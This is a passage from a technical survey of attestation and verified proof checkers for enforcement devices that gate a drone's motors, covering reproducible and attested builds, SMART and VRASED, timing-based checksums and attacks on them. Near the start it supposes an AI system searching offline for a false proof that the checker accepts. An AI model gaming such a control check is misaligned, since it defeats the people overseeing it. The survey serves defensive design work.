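Errors outside the kernel can matter too. Trail of Bits' *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a nonsensical proof that Lean 4.33.1 displayed as checked. The fault, in a function for cutting up strings, affected every stable version up to 4.33.1.

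Kumar's example is the closest to an enforcement device because the attack was in the proof itself. An AI system that writes proofs for a drone could study the published checker and try millions of false proofs offline before submitting one. Using two different checkers in the drone would help less than it seems, since the system could look for a false proof that both accept.

Experience with compilers gives some reason to prefer verified programs. Kanabar (2024) points out that unverified compilers have bugs throughout, whereas the bugs people have found in verified compilers were all in the parts that the proof did not cover or in its assumptions. An inspector of a verified checker therefore knows to examine those parts and assumptions.

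### Rebuilding the binary from source

If the theorem is about source code, someone has to show that the binary came from that source. The traditional method is a *reproducible build*, in which the same source, compiler and settings always produce the same file, bit for bit. The institute compiles the source, hashes the resulting file and compares that hash with the drone's measurement.

Ordinary builds rarely work like this. Compilers insert the date or the name of the folder they ran in, and file systems list files in different orders. A single changed byte gives an unrelated hash, so the institute can't tell from a mismatch whether it has found a timestamp or a back door.

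In *They don't care about this*, Wilde, Gutfleisch and colleagues (2026) tested 115 deployments of software for trusted execution environments, where attestation is supposed to be the main selling point. For 88 of them, the developers had not published the source code, the reference value, or both. The researchers compiled 25 of the remaining 27 and matched the reference value for seven using public instructions and for three more with the developers' help. They could not reproduce 91% of the 115 deployments.

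The obstacles were mostly mundane. Microsoft's CCF matched only after its developers disclosed the folder they had built it in. MongoDB-SGX generates a new certificate during every build, so no two builds can match. Ten of the 12 developers Wilde and colleagues interviewed said they gave reproducibility no priority or hadn't considered it. Three of the seven commercial projects that used tools such as Nix or Bazel, which fix the exact version of every dependency, were reproducible, compared with three of 57 that specified no particular build system.

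A small checker should be one of the easier programs to build reproducibly, and an authority can refuse to certify one that isn't reproducible. The operating system underneath is harder to reproduce. Debian, a large Linux distribution, took twelve years to produce its first fully reproducible image.

### Attesting the build

Hugenroth, Lins and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Builds*, propose to watch the compilation instead of repeating it. Their system works as follows:

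1. A cloud computer starts a fresh virtual machine from a public image, inside a trusted execution environment.
2. A small program in the virtual machine records the hash of the source code.
3. The build runs in a sandbox, and the small program records the hash of the resulting binary.
4. The hardware signs the image's measurement together with both hashes.

The sandbox is needed because a build can execute any code in the project's scripts. The hardware keeps the cloud provider out, but without the sandbox a malicious script could alter the recorded source hash. Startup took 42 seconds, and builds took about 14% longer, or up to 68% longer in the most hardened sandbox. The system compiled an unmodified Linux kernel. Hugenroth and colleagues think it would have prevented or limited the 2020 SolarWinds attack, in which intruders on the company's build server added code to updates without changing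 the source code.

The build machine can be somewhere that the drone's owner cannot reach, so using one attestation to support another need not be circular. Imamura recommends a neutral host for this reason. The build image has its own hash that needs an explanation, which creates a regress, and Hugenroth and colleagues suggest making the first image reproducibly. Arko and Asad (2026), in *Kettle*, did so for their own build system, so anyone can rebuild the image from public source and confirm its measurement. They note that an attested build shows where a binary came from, but not whether the source is safe or the compiler is correct.

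The two methods work well together. Hugenroth and colleagues suggest running one reproducible build on machines from several chip makers, such as Intel, AMD and Arm. If all the outputs agree, the binary is correct as long as at least one maker's hardware is trustworthy, and nobody has to decide which one that is. That would suit treaty partners who distrust each other's chips.

*Verifiable Provenance of Software Artifacts with Zero-Knowledge Compilation* (2026) describes using a cryptographic proof, instead of trusted hardware, to show that a specific compiler produced a given binary from given source code. Imamura considers general-purpose proofs of this type to require too much computation for a heavy software build. A checker of a few hundred lines may be small enough for them to be practical.

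### Public logs of approved binaries

An authority could still quietly approve a second binary for a favoured customer. A *transparency log* makes that hard to hide. It is a public list that the operator can add to, but nobody can remove entries unnoticed. The operator hashes the entries in pairs, then hashes those hashes in pairs, and so on up to a single root. To show that one entry is in a log of a million, the operator supplies about 20 hashes, enough to recompute the root. A similar proof shows that today's log still contains all of yesterday's entries. The operator could show different logs to different people, however, so independent witnesses have to compare roots.

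Delignat-Lavaud, Fournet and colleagues (2025) apply the idea to online services in *Transparent Attested DNS for Confidential Computing Services*. They observe that the owner of an attested messaging service could target one user with a rogue app that accepts a rogue server. Their system publicly logs the policy each service's machines must satisfy, along with the attestations. If drone verifiers accepted only logged binaries, a manufacturer would have to put any special version in the log, where its competitors could see it. Logging a binary doesn't establish that it is acceptable, so the protection depends on someone examining the entry.

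### Keeping the list of approved values

Suppose that the controller measures five components: the bootloader, the operating system, the radio driver, the checker and the airspace map. The authority has approved ten versions of each. If the institute compares only the final register value, it needs a reference value for every combination:

> 10 × 10 × 10 × 10 × 10 = 100,000

If it replays the event log and checks the entries one by one, it needs

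> 10 + 10 + 10 + 10 + 10 = 50

An eleventh radio driver adds 10,000 values to the first list and one to the second. But the second list allows untested combinations, such as a new checker that misreads an old map format, so the institute may need a few extra rules about which versions can be used together.

Linux can keep such a log for files that a running system opens, and Imamura describes policies that allow or forbid particular hashes for particular files. Forbidding the hashes of known bad versions can catch an owner who neglects to update, but not one who wants to cheat, because changing a single byte that doesn't affect how the program runs gives it a new hash. The policy for an enforcement device therefore has to list the allowed hashes.

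Somebody also has to distribute the list. The IETF is drafting a common format for this, the Concise Reference Integrity Manifest (CoRIM), in which a supplier can publish reference values and endorsements for verifiers to read automatically. This reduces clerical work but doesn't ensure that the published values are correct.

### Attesting a property instead of a binary

Ahmad-Reza Sadeghi and Christian Stüble argued in 2004 that a relying party cares about what software does, not which binary does it. In *property-based attestation*, the device therefore proves that its software has a stated property, such as "passes no motor command without a valid proof".

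Imamura describes how later protocols did this. In one that Liqun Chen and colleagues published in 2006, a trusted third party inspects configurations and issues certificates that link their measurements to the property. The device proves that its configuration has such a certificate without revealing to the verifier which configuration it is. A successor from 2008 needs no third party during the protocol. The participants agree on a public list of acceptable configurations, all of which someone must still have inspected, and the device proves that it runs one of them without revealing which.

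Hiding the version helps protect drones somewhat, because an attacker who can read version numbers can pick out the drones with a known flaw. It also makes the authority's work harder, because the authority must be able to withdraw a certificate without seeing who relies on it.

Vivek Haldar, Deepak Chandra and Michael Franz proposed a different scheme in 2004, *semantic remote attestation*. A trusted virtual machine runs the program and attests to its properties. No one has to certify each program, but the verifier has to recognise the virtual machine, presumably by its hash. An enforcement device works in much the same way, since the authority needs to recognise the checker and the software that could interfere with it, but not the autopilot.

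### Whether the certificate only moves the trust

One objection to property certificates is that they replace trust in the vendor with trust in the certifier. Imamura raises this objection to the 2006 protocol, arguing that the certificate shows that the third party signed it but not that the third party inspected anything.

A machine-checkable proof works well when the code is public. Anyone can rerun the proof about cake_lpr in HOL4, the theorem prover that Tan and colleagues used, so a certifier who approved a checker without a valid proof would risk exposure. People still have to judge whether the theorem states the right thing and whether its assumptions fit the drone. The main theorem is only about twenty lines long, but it relies on much longer definitions, including a model of the processor. People also have to trust HOL4, which could have bugs like Lean's. That risk seems smaller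 than the risk in the drone, because certification happens once and in public, and sceptics can take as long as they like, while the drone must judge new proofs from an untrusted source throughout every flight.

Secret code is more difficult, since nobody outside the company can rerun the proof. Imamura's proposal is to run the audit, which could be a proof checker, inside a trusted execution environment that signs the verdict. Write *h* for the hash of the source code, *c* for the hash of the build settings and *m* for the measurement of the binary. The verifier receives two certificates and the device's own evidence:

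> build: source *h* with settings *c* produced binary *m*
>
> audit: source *h* with settings *c* received this verdict
>
> device: binary *m* is running

If the values match, the verdict applies to the running program, even though the verifier has seen neither the source nor the binary. The build and audit programs have to be public, or the verifier would have to trust whoever wrote them instead. Imamura also warns that a company can run many audits and show only the favourable ones, so the authority should specify in advance which audit it requires.

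A certified checker has little need for such secrecy and much to gain from letting rivals attack it. The method would be more useful for the radio drivers and other proprietary software around the checker, where the authority wants to know that the code cannot overwrite the checker or reach the motors. Imamura's prototype does not yet provide that assurance. It ran a syntax check and an off-the-shelf security scanner on a Python script and signed the results, but a clean scan shows only that the scanner found no problems.

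## The least hardware a microcontroller needs

The chip that drives a drone's motors is often a *microcontroller*, a cheap processor with its memory on the same chip. *Formally Verified Hardware/Software Co-Design for Remote Attestation* (De Oliveira Nunes, Eldefrawy and colleagues, 2018) takes Texas Instruments' MSP430 as typical of the smallest class. It runs at 8 to 25 MHz, has 4 to 16 kilobytes of working memory, and can address only about 64 kilobytes, including the program. If such a chip has final control over the motors, the aviation authority needs evidence about its software too.

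A TPM is too expensive for a microcontroller. El Defrawy, Francillon and colleagues (2012) put its price close to that of the microcontroller in *SMART*. A TEE needs processor features that these chips lack. Manufacturers often omit even virtual memory and the division between user and supervisor programs to save money and energy, as Koeberl, Schulz and colleagues point out in *TrustLite*. On such a chip, any program can read any byte, so malware could read an attestation key. DICE is cheaper but measures software only at start-up, whereas the designs below let the testing institute request a new measurement while the controller is running.

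The controller needs a secret as well as a hash of its memory, because malware with a copy of the approved program could compute the same hash. Public-key cryptography is slow on a microcontroller. One elliptic-curve key exchange takes an MSP430 about 9 million clock cycles, or more than a second at 8 MHz. Most of these designs therefore use a single key *K* that the controller and the institute share. The evidence is a *message authentication code*, a short string that only a holder of *K* can compute from the data. It is usually an HMAC, the keyed hash that DICE can also use.

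Anyone who can check such a code can also forge one. The institute could fabricate a drone's evidence, and so could a manufacturer that kept a copy of *K*. A regulator may accept that risk, but rival states would need either a go-between they both trust or a chip large enough for signatures.

### SMART

SMART protects *K* with a small change to the chip and does the rest in software. It needs a key that only the attestation code can read, attestation code that nobody can alter or interrupt, and erasure of every trace of the key afterwards. An attestation runs as follows:

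1. The institute sends a nonce and the first and last addresses of the memory it wants measured. It can also name an address where the controller should continue afterwards.
2. The controller's ordinary software calls the attestation code, which is in read-only memory. This code switches off *interrupts*, the signals that make a processor drop one program and run another.
3. The code computes an HMAC with *K* over the request and every byte in the chosen range.
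4. It puts the result in ordinary memory and erases its working variables.
5. It jumps to the address that the institute named, with interrupts still off. If there was none, it restores the interrupts and returns.
6. The institute computes the same HMAC from its own copy of the approved program and compares the two.

The added circuit monitors the *program counter*, which holds the address of the current instruction. If an instruction outside the attestation code tries to read *K*, the circuit resets the processor. It also does so if a program enters the attestation code anywhere but the first instruction or leaves it anywhere but the last. Otherwise malware could jump into the middle, skip the erasure and look for the key in memory. An attacker could also cut the power halfway through, so the chip clears its memory at every reset.

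El Defrawy and colleagues built SMART into open-source copies of two commercial microcontrollers, changing fewer than 200 lines of each hardware design. The chips grew by about 10%, mostly because of the 4 to 6 kilobytes of read-only memory that hold the attestation code. Measuring one kilobyte took 287 milliseconds at 8 MHz. The jump in step 5 is an early version of a proof of execution. *Provable Execution in Real-Time Embedded Systems* (2025) develops such proofs for devices with deadlines.

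### Sancus, TrustLite, TyTAN and HYDRA

SMART protects one fixed program, while Sancus protects several, each with its own code and data. Sancus gives the processor new instructions for loading and measuring these programs. The hardware does all the measuring, so no software has to be trusted for it. This is fast but takes a lot of circuitry. De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues report that Sancus adds 12 times as many look-up tables (the basic logic elements of a reprogrammable chip) as their own design, VRASED.

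TrustLite, from 2014, moves the rules into a table whose entries specify which code may access which memory. At start-up, a software loader fills in the table and locks it, so even the operating system can't change it until the next reset. TrustLite also permits interrupts. When one arrives, the hardware saves the registers in the interrupted program's private memory and clears them before the operating system takes over. On a reprogrammable chip, TrustLite's fixed hardware overhead was about half that of Sancus, although it extended a much larger 32-bit processor.

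Small processors usually control motors and other peripherals by writing to particular memory addresses. Koeberl and colleagues let the table reserve those addresses for a single protected program, which makes it especially useful for an enforcement device. A drone could reserve its motor addresses for the program that demands an approved proof. Malware elsewhere in the controller then could not drive the motors, though an owner could still rewire them.

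TyTAN can load protected programs while the device is running and still meet deadlines. Brasser, El Mahjoub and colleagues tested it on a simulated cruise control in *TyTAN*. Loading the program that reads the radar took 27.8 milliseconds, but the two programs that read the accelerator pedal and controlled the speed each still ran 1,500 times a second, because other programs can interrupt the loading and measuring. TyTAN prevents a program from running while it is being measured, so the program can't change during the measurement.

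HYDRA suits somewhat larger chips. It replaces most of the special hardware with secure boot and seL4, a small operating-system kernel that researchers have proved correct. That proof doesn't cover HYDRA's attestation, and De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues list verifying it as future work.

### Two flaws in the earlier designs

None of these attestation designs came with a proof. El Defrawy and colleagues argued informally that SMART was secure and left formal verification for later. While trying to formally verify their own design, De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues found that SMART relied on interrupts stopping the moment the code switches them off. Interrupts actually stop after a short delay, and one that occurs during that delay could expose *K*.

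They also report that TrustLite is vulnerable to *self-relocating malware*. Suppose a controller measures its memory from the bottom up and malware sits in the upper half. Once the controller has measured the lower half, the malware uses an interrupt to take control, copies itself into the lower half and restores the approved bytes in the upper half. The measurement then continues and finds nothing wrong, because every byte was correct when the controller read it, even though the malware was in memory the whole time.

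### VRASED

VRASED consists of a hardware monitor and an attestation routine in read-only memory. De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues assume that the attacker controls all other software and any *direct memory access* (DMA) controller, a circuit that moves data to and from memory without involving the processor.

The monitor reads seven signals. They give the program counter, whether an interrupt has arrived, which address the processor is using and whether it is reading or writing, and which address DMA is using and whether it is active. The monitor's only output is a reset. Its rules are:

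| The monitor resets the processor if | This prevents |
|---|---|
| other code or DMA reads the key | theft of the key |
| a program enters the routine after its first instruction or leaves before its last | misuse of fragments of the routine |
| an interrupt arrives during the routine | leaks and relocation |
| other code or DMA touches the routine's private memory | recovery of values computed from the key |
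| the routine writes anywhere except its private memory and the result area | changes to the memory under measurement |
| DMA is active during the routine | relocation with DMA's help |

Another rule keeps the reset signal on until the program counter returns to zero, so that no part of the key remains in a register.

De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues wrote the rules in *linear temporal logic* (LTL), which adds operators for time to ordinary logic. **G** means "at every moment", **F** "at some future moment" and **U** "until". Write *PC* for the program counter. The rule that protects the key from other code is

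> **G** { *PC* outside the routine ∧ read enabled ∧ address within the key → reset }

The monitor is a finite-state machine, so a program called a model checker can examine every state the monitor can reach. The researchers automatically translated the hardware design into the language of one such checker, NuSMV. It confirmed all the rules together in 0.28 seconds, using less than 14 megabytes of memory.

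The routine derives a one-time key from *K* and the institute's challenge, then computes an HMAC of the memory. Its HMAC code comes from HACL\*, a library with machine-checked proofs that the code computes the right function, stays within its own memory and never branches on a secret, so its running time reveals nothing about the key. The library doesn't erase its working memory, so the monitor has to guard that memory.

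### The two theorems and their assumptions

The rules and the properties of the HMAC code together imply a *soundness* theorem. Let *A* be the attested memory, *M* its contents at the start, *c* the challenge and *R* the area that holds the challenge and later the result. KDF is the function that derives the one-time key.

> **G** { *PC* = first ∧ *A* = *M* ∧ *R* = *c* ∧ (¬reset **U** *PC* = last) → **F** [ *PC* = last ∧ *R* = HMAC(KDF(*K*, *c*), *M*) ] }

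If the routine starts and reaches its last instruction without a reset, the result is the correct HMAC of memory *A* as it was at the start. The proof has to rule out every way *A* could change in between. The processor can't leave the routine early, the routine can't write to *A*, and DMA is off, so self-relocating malware can't move while the routine runs.

The *security* theorem covers an attacker who may alter the memory and call the routine as often as they like, within a realistic limit on computing time. The attacker then receives a random challenge and wins by producing a valid HMAC for contents that the memory did not have when the routine ran. The researchers first prove in LTL that other software can never read *K* or anything in the routine's private memory. They then show that an attacker with more than a negligible chance of winning could also forge HMACs in general, which cryptographers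 believe is infeasible.

Seven axioms support all this:

- A1: the program counter always holds the address of the current instruction.
- A2: the processor's signals correctly show each address that it reads or writes.
- A3: the DMA signals do the same for DMA.
- A4: a reset sets every register to zero.
- A5: every interrupt raises the interrupt signal.
- A6: a compiled function leaves nothing behind in the registers it used.
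- A7: the compiler preserves the meaning of the verified HMAC code.

De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues say that OpenMSP430, the open-source processor they modified, satisfies the first five. The last two require trust in an ordinary compiler, because nobody had a verified one for chips this small. The theorem about the proof checker cake_lpr is stronger here because it covers the machine code.

The researchers exclude physical attacks by assuming that the attacker can't alter the read-only memory, cause hardware faults or learn secrets by measuring the chip. They regard tamper resistance as a separate problem with standard remedies. Their assumption leaves out physical attacks by the drone's owner, who can work on the chip for months. An owner who extracts *K* can answer every challenge from a laptop without contradicting either theorem.

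The theorems also don't cover the time after the routine ends, when malware can return, and they don't guarantee that the drone stays in the air. Someone could keep the controller busy measuring itself by sending a stream of false requests, so VRASED has an optional version that first checks an HMAC on the request and rejects any challenge that isn't higher than the last.

### Cost

The additions to the MSP430 were small:

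| | Original processor | With VRASED |
|---|---|---|
| Look-up tables | 1,842 | 1,964 |
| Registers | 684 | 721 |
| Logic cells | 3,044 | 3,237 |
| Added read-only memory | – | 4.5 KB |
| Reserved working memory | – | 2.3 KB |

The reservation would take more than half the working memory of a model with 4 kilobytes. The researchers offer a version without the reservation, which computes a second, dummy HMAC to overwrite what the first one left in memory. This doubles the running time, and the chip must also erase its memory whenever it starts.

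The standard version of VRASED takes 3.6 million cycles to measure 4 kilobytes, compared with 9.2 million for SMART and 1.3 million for Sancus. At 8 MHz, VRASED's measurement takes 0.45 seconds, during which the controller can't respond to anything. If the controller adjusted its motors as often as TyTAN ran its cruise-control programs, it would miss 675 adjustments in a row, so a drone with a single such chip should attest only on the ground.

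Another approach is to allow interrupts but measure blocks of memory in a secret random order, so that malware can't tell which blocks are done. *SMARM+* (2026) analyses such shuffled measurements for real-time devices. Suppose that the malware fits in one of *n* blocks and jumps to a random block before each measurement. It escapes each one with probability 1 − 1/*n*, and the whole round with probability

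> (1 − 1/*n*)ⁿ ≈ 37%

After 13 independent rounds, the chance is about two in a million. The controller stays responsive but does 13 times the work, and the guarantee is only statistical.

### Attacks on the verified designs

Bognar, Van Bulck and Piessens (2022), in *Mind the Gap*, tested how well the security proofs for VRASED and a version of Sancus matched the hardware. They found numerous attacks on the two implementations, each of which violated a property that the designers had proved. Some exploited simple programming errors, and another used DMA to extract information through a new side channel. Van Bulck (2024), in *Beyond the Surface*, counts more than 16 places where the models were wrong or incomplete.

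These attacks are working examples of Fetzer's objection that a proof concerns a model and not a machine. Bognar and colleagues published patches but warn that these fix individual faults, not their causes, and that the same attacks may affect later designs built on VRASED's code. The proofs were still useful, because the attempt to write them exposed the flaws in SMART and TrustLite. A regulator should ask for both a proof and a period of hostile testing.

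### Chips that a manufacturer can buy

SMART, Sancus and VRASED all change the processor, so a drone maker can't add them to a chip it has already bought. Some MSP430 chips already include a form of memory isolation, meant to protect a company's code from copying. *Intellectual Property Exposure* (Bognar, Magnus and colleagues, 2024) found that this isolation closely resembles a TEE but has several fundamental hardware weaknesses.

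Some larger microcontrollers have hardware that supports stronger attestation. *RunPBA* (Cirne, Sousa and colleagues, 2025) describes an attestation system for unmodified Arm chips. TrustZone, Arm's hardware for separating trusted from ordinary software, protects the attestation code. Another Arm feature, PACBTI, attaches a cryptographic code to the addresses that determine where a program continues, and restricts where its jumps can land. The system can then report attempts to divert a program from its intended path, which a hash of the program would miss. It slowed two sets of test programs by 1.1% and 4.7% on average. Only two Arm processor designs for microcontrollers, the Cortex-M85 and Cortex-M52, had PACBTI. An attacker may also still be able to chain whole functions together in an unintended order. LO-FAT and LiteHAX, two earlier systems for the open RISC-V architecture, also monitor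 a program's path but need custom hardware.

### Where to put the proof checker

An MSP430 can attest its software, but it is too small for a general proof checker. The tests of cake_lpr set aside 4 gigabytes of memory. A drone's proofs should be much shorter than the test proofs, and a checker could read them piece by piece. But it must keep the clauses that later steps need. At ten bytes per clause, 16 kilobytes would hold about 1,600. Multiplying two 16-bit numbers takes roughly 4,000 clauses in a textbook encoding, so a formula with even one multiplication would not fit. TyTAN's processor is a more realistic host, but its operating system alone occupies about 250 kilobytes.

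For a rule as simple as "stay inside this box", the microcontroller could compare coordinates directly, without proofs. For more complex rules, the checker belongs on a larger processor with a TPM or TEE, and the microcontroller should obey only commands that carry a valid authentication code from the checker. El Defrawy and colleagues suggest something similar for pacemakers, where the hardware would let a program deliver impulses only if the program came with a valid HMAC.

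The authority would then need evidence from both chips. The larger chip's evidence must show that it runs the certified checker, and the microcontroller's must show that its program rejects unapproved commands. Someone must also establish that only the checker has access to the key for approving commands, because otherwise the autopilot could approve its own commands.

Speed limits this arrangement too. SMART took 48 milliseconds to compute an HMAC over 32 bytes at 8 MHz, which allows about 20 commands a second. That is fast enough to approve short stretches of flight, but not each motor adjustment. The microcontroller would have to keep the drone within each approved stretch by itself, which would add code to certify. A hardware circuit for the hash function would be faster but would make the chip larger.

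Many microcontrollers now have two or more processors, but running the checker on one and the autopilot on another may not isolate them. Hoffmann and Tippenhauer (2026) point out that such processors share memory and peripherals, and that on some chips each has almost unlimited access to everything. On those chips, the autopilot's processor could overwrite the checker or write to the motor addresses itself. VRASED's proof wouldn't rule this out, because its model has only one processor.

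## Attestation by timing, without trusted hardware

All the microcontroller designs depend on a key that malware can't read. Millions of machines already in use have no such key, and nobody can add one to a finished chip. *Software-based attestation* relies on timing instead. The verifier asks the device to compute a checksum over its own memory and times the reply. Malware with a copy of the approved program can still compute the correct checksum, but staying hidden takes extra computation, which delays the reply.

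### The timed checksum

Arvind Seshadri and colleagues published an early scheme of this kind, SWATT, in 2004. It was meant for small embedded devices, such as the chip that drives the drone's motors. A test runs as follows:

1. The testing institute sends a nonce and starts its clock.
2. The controller uses the nonce to start a pseudo-random number generator, which picks an address in memory.
3. The controller mixes the contents of that address into a running checksum, picks another address, and repeats this many times.
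4. It returns the checksum. The institute computes the same value from its own copy of the approved program, and fails the controller if the answer is wrong or late.

Malware that has overwritten part of the program can keep the original bytes in spare memory and supply them when the checksum reads that part. But the order of the reads depends on the nonce, so the malware can't predict which reads will fall in the part it overwrote. It has to check the address of every read, which takes a few clock cycles each time.

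Random reads repeat some addresses before reaching others. For a memory of *n* bytes, 2*n* ln *n* reads miss at least one byte with probability at most 1/*n*. For 64 kilobytes, that is about 1.45 million reads. If each read took 25 cycles on an 8 MHz chip (an illustrative figure), the checksum would take 4.5 seconds, and a three-cycle test on every read would add more than half a second. The institute could detect that delay over almost any connection.

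Faster processors leave less room. Ten million iterations at 1 GHz, each slowed by one cycle, add

> 10,000,000 ÷ 1,000,000,000 per second = 0.01 seconds

The institute can subtract a constant network delay, but a delay that varies by more than 10 milliseconds can hide the malware's extra work. If the delay varied by 50 milliseconds, the controller would need more than 50 million iterations.

### Pioneer

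*Pioneer* (Seshadri, Luk and colleagues, 2005) extended the method to a 2.8 GHz Intel Pentium 4 Xeon. Its checksum covers only a small verification program, which includes the checksum code. After the checksum, that program hashes a larger one, sends the hash to the verifier and starts the larger program with ordinary interrupts off. This lets the verifier identify the program running now without restarting the machine.

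An attacker could run an altered copy of the checksum code and point it at an intact copy elsewhere in memory. To expose this, the researchers made the checksum depend on where the running code is in memory. They divided the code into four blocks. Each block uses the checksum so far to choose which block runs next, and mixes the address of the jump into the checksum. The altered code needs more space, so the attacker has to move the blocks apart, convert each address and then convert it back. The fastest way the researchers found to do this takes two short instructions and adds 0.6 cycles per iteration.

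Write *c* for the clock speed, *o* for the attacker's extra cycles per iteration and *a* for the greatest head start that an attacker could have. The number of iterations *n* then has to satisfy

> *n* > *c* × *a* / *o*

The researchers set *a* at 0.2516 milliseconds, of which 0.25 milliseconds was the time a message might take to cross their local network and return. The formula gives about 1.2 million iterations, but they used 2.5 million to reduce false alarms. An honest reply took about 49 milliseconds to compute. The altered code took about half a millisecond, or 1%, longer.

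Seshadri and colleagues ran tests for two hours from each of two places on the network. Replies from the altered code were always late, but at one of the places 5 of 60 replies from the unaltered code were late too. They suggest measuring the network delay just before each test.

The scheme also needs the checksum code to be the fastest possible. Otherwise, an attacker can write a faster version and use the time saved to hide. The researchers had no proof that their code was the fastest possible. When they inserted instructions that do nothing, some of them did not increase the running time, so an attacker could have put useful instructions there.

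In a trial, Pioneer checked a Linux kernel every five seconds for *rootkits*, malware that hides inside an operating system. It found the only public rootkit for that kernel series and slowed three ordinary tasks by 1.5% to 3.2%. However, a malicious kernel could remove itself when a challenge arrived. A drone's owner could likewise restore the approved software for the test and then replace it.

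### Attacks that avoid the delay

Wurster and colleagues found in 2005 that an attacker could defeat self-checksumming code without slowing it down. Programs use virtual addresses, which the processor translates into physical ones. Many processors store recent translations in two separate lists, one for fetching instructions and one for reading data. An attacker who controls the operating system can map the same virtual address to altered code in the first list and to a clean copy in the second. The processor then executes the altered code while the checksum reads the clean copy, and no read takes any longer.

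Seshadri and colleagues explained how to adapt this attack to Pioneer and acknowledged that their implementation did not stop it. They proposed two remedies. The first is to give the code more virtual addresses than the lists can hold and switch between them at random, which pushes out the false entry. The second is to run the code in a special processor mode that doesn't translate addresses. The attack doesn't work on the smallest microcontrollers because they have no virtual memory.

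Castelluccia, Francillon and colleagues (2009), in *On the difficulty of software-based attestation of embedded devices*, presented two general attacks on attestation schemes for small devices. The first uses *return-oriented programming*, in which the attacker adds only a list of addresses and no instructions. Each address points to a fragment of the approved program that ends by fetching the next address. A checksum over program memory alone does not detect this attack, because the list is data. In the second attack, malware compresses the approved program to make room for itself and decompresses the parts that the checksum needs.

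One defense against the first attack is to include data memory in the checksum, after the controller resets its memory to a known state. Without the reset, the institute couldn't predict the checksum, because data change while a device works. Filling unused memory with random values makes the second attack harder, because an attacker can't compress them.

Frederik Armknecht and colleagues put such requirements into a formal framework in 2013. *TRUSTCHECKPOINTS* (Doku and Dinda, 2025) summarises the framework as showing that a scheme is provably secure if the memory's contents are incompressible, the scheme's cryptographic parts behave like ideal functions and the attacker's time is limited. A designer can use these conditions to work out what to establish about a particular chip, but the framework does not supply a working scheme. The attack through address translation shows how easily a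 real processor can depart from a model.

### A faster helper

A device can also send the nonce to a faster computer that has a copy of the approved program, then pass on the correct checksum that computer returns. Seshadri and colleagues rule this out by assuming that the device can contact only the verifier during the test, for example because a single cable connects them.

If an honest checksum takes *T* seconds and the helper is *f* times as fast, the attacker saves

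> *T* × (1 − 1/*f*)

A helper that is twice as fast would cut Pioneer's 49-millisecond checksum by about 24 milliseconds. A signal in optical fibre could travel 2,400 kilometres and back in that time, so even a computer in another country might be close enough to help. More iterations would expose smaller changes to the code, but they would also increase the time the helper saves. A better checksum doesn't solve the problem either, because the helper computes it as specified.

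The helper could be on the drone itself. Many drones could carry a second, faster computer for the camera or autopilot, and a wire between the two processors would add almost no delay.

### A checksum with a proven minimum cost

El Defrawy and colleagues, who designed SMART, complained that software-based schemes lacked concrete guarantees. In 2019 Virgil Gligor and Maverick Woo offered one: a checksum for which they could prove the least time and memory that any program would need. Doku and Dinda give the function as

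> H(*v*) = (*v*₀ ⊕ *s*₀) + (*v*₁ ⊕ *s*₁)*x* + (*v*₂ ⊕ *s*₂)*x*² + … + (*v*_d ⊕ *s*_d)*x*^d  (mod *p*)

Here *v*₀ to *v*_d are the words in memory, *p* is a prime number and *x* is a random number from the verifier. The operation ⊕ combines two words bit by bit, so each *s* disguises one word of memory. The device computes the *s* values from *k* further random numbers, so that knowing *k* − 1 *s* values reveals nothing about any other.

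The device evaluates this by *Horner's rule*. With three disguised words *a*₀, *a*₁ and *a*₂, it computes

> (*a*₂*x* + *a*₁)*x* + *a*₀

This takes one multiplication and one addition per step and stores only a running total. Gligor and Woo proved that, on a model computer that resembles ordinary processors, any program that returns the right answer needs at least *k* + 22 words of memory and (6*k* − 4) × 6*d* clock cycles, except with a probability of at most 3/*p*. With *k* = 64 and *d* = 1,000,000, that comes to 86 words and 2.28 billion cycles, or 2.3 seconds at 1 GHz. If the checksum covers all the fast memory, malware can't remain there, and fetching it from slower memory would exceed the time allowed.

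Gligor and Woo call the result *unconditional* because it requires neither a secret nor a limit on the attacker's computing power. Even a quantum computer wouldn't help the attacker find a shortcut. The result still depends on physical conditions, because the verifier has to know how fast the device is, and the bound applies only to the device's own processor. Another computer connected to the device could still answer sooner.

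### What TRUSTCHECKPOINTS measured

Doku and Dinda describe their system as the first working version of Gligor and Woo's idea. The verifier physically possesses the device and has measured the expected time on a trusted device of the same type. It restores the device's memory to a saved state, then sends the challenge. A separate microcontroller, connected by a cable, serves as the stopwatch. The attacker may control all the software but can't alter the hardware, the stopwatch or the cable. The processor's clock speed must stay fixed, and the verifier must be able to trust or disable any peripheral that can write to memory.

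The device was a RockPro64, a small commercial computer board with an Arm Cortex-A53 processor. It made 500 passes over 192 kilobytes of fast on-chip memory in about 9.59 seconds. The standard deviation across honest runs was 0.185 milliseconds. The researchers then simulated the smallest possible malware, a single instruction that the attacker has to swap out on every pass. Swapping it to main memory added about 4 milliseconds in total, and swapping it to a faster region reserved for peripherals added about 1 millisecond.

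They ran each case 50 times and tried three statistical rules for telling honest runs from attacks. None of the rules missed an attack, though one wrongly flagged 9% of honest runs in the harder case. With only 50 runs, the true miss rate could plausibly be as high as about 6%, but the verifier can reduce it by repeating the challenge.

A single pass over the board's full 4 gigabytes took about 28 minutes, so Doku and Dinda recommend checking the on-chip memory first and then using the code there to hash the rest. They also simulated an attack on the full scan by making one small transfer to flash storage. One statistical test clearly distinguished the attack from runs without it, but the other gave a *p*-value of 0.097, above the usual threshold of 0.05. The evidence is therefore much weaker for large memories than for the small on-chip memory.

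Doku and Dinda had to keep the processor from overheating, because overheating slows it down more than the malware does. They also warn that the firmware on ordinary PC processors can interrupt any program, and that outsiders usually can't inspect this firmware.

### SAGE on an AI chip

Timing-based attestation could be useful for AI chips made without attestation keys. In *SAGE*, Ivanov, Rothenberger and colleagues (2023) tried it on Nvidia's A100, from the generation before Nvidia added built-in attestation. Adrian Perrig, who helped design Pioneer, was a co-author.

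SAGE's verifier is a program in an SGX enclave on the main processor of the same machine as the A100, about half a microsecond away. The checksum occupies all 108 of the A100's multiprocessors and all their registers, so another program can't run beside it without causing a delay. The verifier and the A100 then agree on a secret key, which protects later commands and data. SAGE removes the need for a built-in key in the A100, but the machine still needs one because an outside party has to attest the enclave first.

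The unmodified checksum code took 0.4941 seconds on average, and the researchers set the limit at 0.4964 seconds. After they added one instruction that does nothing, the shortest time was 0.4966 seconds, 0.2 milliseconds over the limit, so the system could detect a single added instruction.

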